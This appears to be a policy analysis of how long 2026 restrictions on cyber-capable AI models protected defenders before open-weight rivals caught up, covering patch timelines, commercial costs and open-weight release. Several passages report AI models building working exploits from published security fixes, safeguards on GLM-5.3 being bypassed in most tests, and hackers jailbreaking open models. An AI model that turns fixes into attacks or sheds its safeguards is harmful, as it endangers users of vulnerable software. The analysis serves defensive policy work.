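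The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put it at six to seven months in October, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists scores of 160 for GLM-5.3 (an open-weight model from China's Z.ai), 162 for GPT-5.5, 165 for Mythos Preview, and 171 for the best closed models, with the caveat that some scores come from only a few tests.

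That estimate also includes some weeks after GLM-5.3's release. Z.ai planned to publish the model's weights at the end of August. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so the wait for a model of GLM-5.3's level was a little under five months.

UK AISI has since measured g for Mythos 5 directly. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the institute's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Attackers waited 145 days from the June 12 order until the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

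| Restriction | d | g | Most time defenders could have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | 2 to 7 months | 13 days |
| June order, for Mythos 5 | 18 days | 145 days | 18 days |
| Full review under the executive order | up to 30 days | 2 to 7 months | 30 days |
| Anthropic's own limit on Mythos Preview | no end date | 5 to 7 months | 5 to 7 months |

The period in the last row starts on April 7 and ends with the arrival of GLM-5.3 at the earliest or Kimi K3.1 Pro at the latest. Anthropic's decision in April to choose its own users therefore gave defenders far more time than any government measure did.

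The estimated lag of open models can change by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. An official who needs to know when a restriction will stop working should therefore rely on private tests of the relevant skill.

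### A rival closed model

Closed models can also substitute for a restricted model. On June 22, ten days into the export-control order, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. For anyone who could get the OpenAI model, g was at most 10 days, and the protection fell from 18 days to 10.

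OpenAI offered the update as part of its work with security companies and researchers, so a criminal would have needed a stolen or resold account to use it. OpenAI announced at the same time that it was working with more organizations abroad, including some in Japan, South Korea, Canada and several European countries. So the government was barring foreigners from one company's model while a competitor offered some of them a similar one.

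The two models' CyberGym scores differ by only 1.8 points, but this does not prove that the models were equally dangerous, because reproducing a known flaw is easier than building a complete attack. For example, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym in August, above Mythos 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it solved only 105 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym within two hours, according to Z.ai's figures in noze's *GLM-5.3*.

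Judging by CyberGym results, attackers would have had an open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 about 77 days after the June order, when Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights. Judging by results on UK AISI's simulated networks, they would have had one 68 days after that.

### How long repairs take

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best-documented case. It fixed 423 security bugs in April with access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate, so a well-staffed software maker can evidently fix hundreds of bugs in a month.

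People then have to install the fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, partly to protect users who are slow to update. If that precaution reflects how long the slowest users take, p is several months even for a popular browser. Hospitals and water plants probably need longer because they often lack staff for this work. A 30-day restriction can therefore give developers time to write many fixes, but it can't give everyone time to install them. A five-month restriction might be long enough for both at well-run organizations.

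Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that an attacker could read files from a user's computer once the user visited a malicious webpage. The researchers worked in an offline test environment and could not repeat the result with Chrome.

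Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code, and each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

So defenders have a second, often shorter deadline, which runs from when the fix becomes public. Restricting a new model for longer does not extend this deadline once attackers have a model like GLM-5.3. Software makers can help by shortening the time between publishing a change to their code and sending users the update.

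### Flaws found by early users

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was useful to defenders. But the figure comes from Anthropic, which ran the program, and it doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed.

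It also measures the benefit of access, not of the restriction. Mozilla would have found bugs in Firefox with Mythos Preview even if everyone else had had the model too. The restriction's benefit is the attacks it prevented by keeping the model from criminals, which nobody can count directly.

Some of the improvement would have come without a restricted model. Mozilla credits its results to more capable models and to much better techniques for using them. In February, Anthropic had already found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6, which was on general sale. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that, without such models, researchers could already find many of the bugs that Mythos finds. But the jump to 423 fixes in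 a month was much larger than the one in February, so Mythos Preview probably sped up the work considerably.

GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, is supposed to reduce p by checking reports and coordinating patches. It played no part in the Firefox fixes, which came three months before it opened. The agencies that Protect Democracy sued have released none of the records it requested, including the terms on which companies join. To judge the clearinghouse, outsiders would need to know how soon a patch is released after a report arrives, and how many affected organizations install it. A count of reports received would not be enough, because it doesn't show whether the flaws were fixed.

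### The attacks of fall 2026

In October security researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities, including ones in PHP and GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyberattack responders were under strain. According to CyberScoop in November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones.

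The timing fits the theory that the defenders' head start ended when GLM-5.3 became available. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a stake in this comparison.

Timing alone does not show that GLM-5.3 caused the rise. Defenders were also using AI to look for flaws, and each flaw they disclose adds to the total even if nobody exploits it. The British agency said the attacks were of familiar kinds but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. If so, attackers did not need a model as capable as Mythos, and restricting Mythos could not have stopped most of the attacks.

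Lambert, who studies open models, went further in early fall, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had come out with open weights in April, because little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. He expected more incidents, but no sudden collapse of digital infrastructure. He largely kept this view after Black October, though he wrote that he was nervous about it. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

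Lambert's argument leaves out the work defenders did between April and the end of August, when they used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. GLM-5.3 therefore arrived in a better-protected world than an open Mythos would have in April, and the restriction could be why the damage in September was limited. Lambert could still be right, but the experience with GLM-5.3 can't settle the question.

Comparing software products would give better evidence. Investigators could count the serious attacks on products whose makers had early access, and on similar products whose makers did not, before and after GLM-5.3 appeared. If early access worked, the first group should have fared better. The comparison would have to account for Anthropic choosing large, well-defended companies first, since these might have done better even without its help.

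### Lost sales and customers

Besides disrupting customers in June and harming diplomatic relations, the restrictions left the companies less time to sell their models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an estimate of the loss. Anthropic could keep part of its business because Opus 4.8 stayed on sale. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sales mostly came 13 days later than planned.

Delays hurt developers because their leads are short. Anthropic had 64 days before an open-weight model caught up with Fable 5.1. For a developer with that lead, a 13-day delay takes up a fifth of the time and a 30-day review nearly half. Developers lose less when the review overlaps with testing they would have done anyway. They lose more when the restriction comes as a surprise, as in June, because they have already booked staff, computing power and advertising for the launch.

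Critics say the restrictions also pushed customers toward Chinese models. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the head of the American startup Lindy had moved all the company's traffic to DeepSeek, and that Coinbase and Shopify were using Chinese open-weight models. But the reason given in each case is cost, and none of these companies is reported to have switched because it lost access to Fable 5.

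Much of the appeal of Chinese models is their low price. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one attempt at the institute's simulated corporate network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Demand for Chinese models stayed high after the controls ended and foreign customers could use Fable 5 again. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity.

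American companies can compete on price too. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot's model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers who were already considering a cheaper model may still have switched because the restrictions gave them a second reason to leave. The best evidence of this would be a jump in switching during the 18 days of the June order, especially among Anthropic's foreign customers.

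Z.ai saw a commercial opening. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. The argument is self-interested, but limiting access to a short list of approved users does have a real drawback. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no way to get Mythos 5 but can download GLM-5.3 for free.

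The restrictions harm smaller American companies mainly by creating uncertainty. A startup that builds its product on one frontier model could lose access to it without warning. It can pay engineers to keep the product working with a second supplier, or accept the risk. Leicht expects the government to extend its influence to cloud companies, which would have to ask permission before hosting certain models, and he predicts that buyers and sellers often won't know in advance whether it will be granted. Such a rule would be hardest on small developers of open-weight models, since they rely on other companies' servers to reach most of their customers. The rule is still only a prediction, and nobody has counted the startups that have closed or changed their plans because of the existing restrictions.

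### Models that nobody can recall

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that it was already too late to keep such abilities from attackers. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. A security consultant said in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2.

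Uren was right about the trend but about four months early. GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Opus 4.6, which almost never turned a flaw into a working exploit. No downloadable model matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests until November. Since then, keeping Mythos 5 from attackers has been much less valuable, and the argument for restricting access applies mainly to newer and stronger models.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government has few options. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. As with any open-weight model, people who run it on their own computers can remove these protections. Many users of the previous version, GLM-5.2, would not have needed to remove any. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught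 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Officials could pressure the companies that host open models or forbid government contractors to use them, and Leicht describes both as likely next steps. These measures would mostly affect law-abiding customers, but they could also hinder a small criminal group that can't afford the hardware to run a very large model. That obstacle is temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year or less. The measures would hardly affect a foreign intelligence service, which can buy its own servers.

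More can be done before a model's weights are released, and Chinese developers now often offer a model on their own servers first. Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and its weights 12 days later. Western testers and software makers can use this time to measure what the model can do and to look for the software flaws it can find. The US government cannot order a Chinese company to wait longer, but it could use talks with Beijing to ask for a longer delay. American developers of open-weight models could also delay releasing their weights.

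Developers might also learn to remove dangerous skills in a way that further training can't reverse. Leicht recommends research on this and tests of whether it works. Hacking skills would be difficult to remove, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has most of the knowledge needed to exploit them.

Restrictions on closed models could help indirectly by increasing g. If Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models, as American agencies allege, then keeping a new model from them should slow them down. The evidence so far doesn't show such an effect. UK AISI estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and found in December that it was about the same. The gap might have narrowed further without the restrictions, but the restrictions probably didn't last long enough to make much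 difference.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with Astra's hacking skills will become available to download between January and early April 2027, and anyone will be able to remove its safeguards. Software makers and infrastructure operators can treat January as the deadline for fixing the flaws Astra can find.
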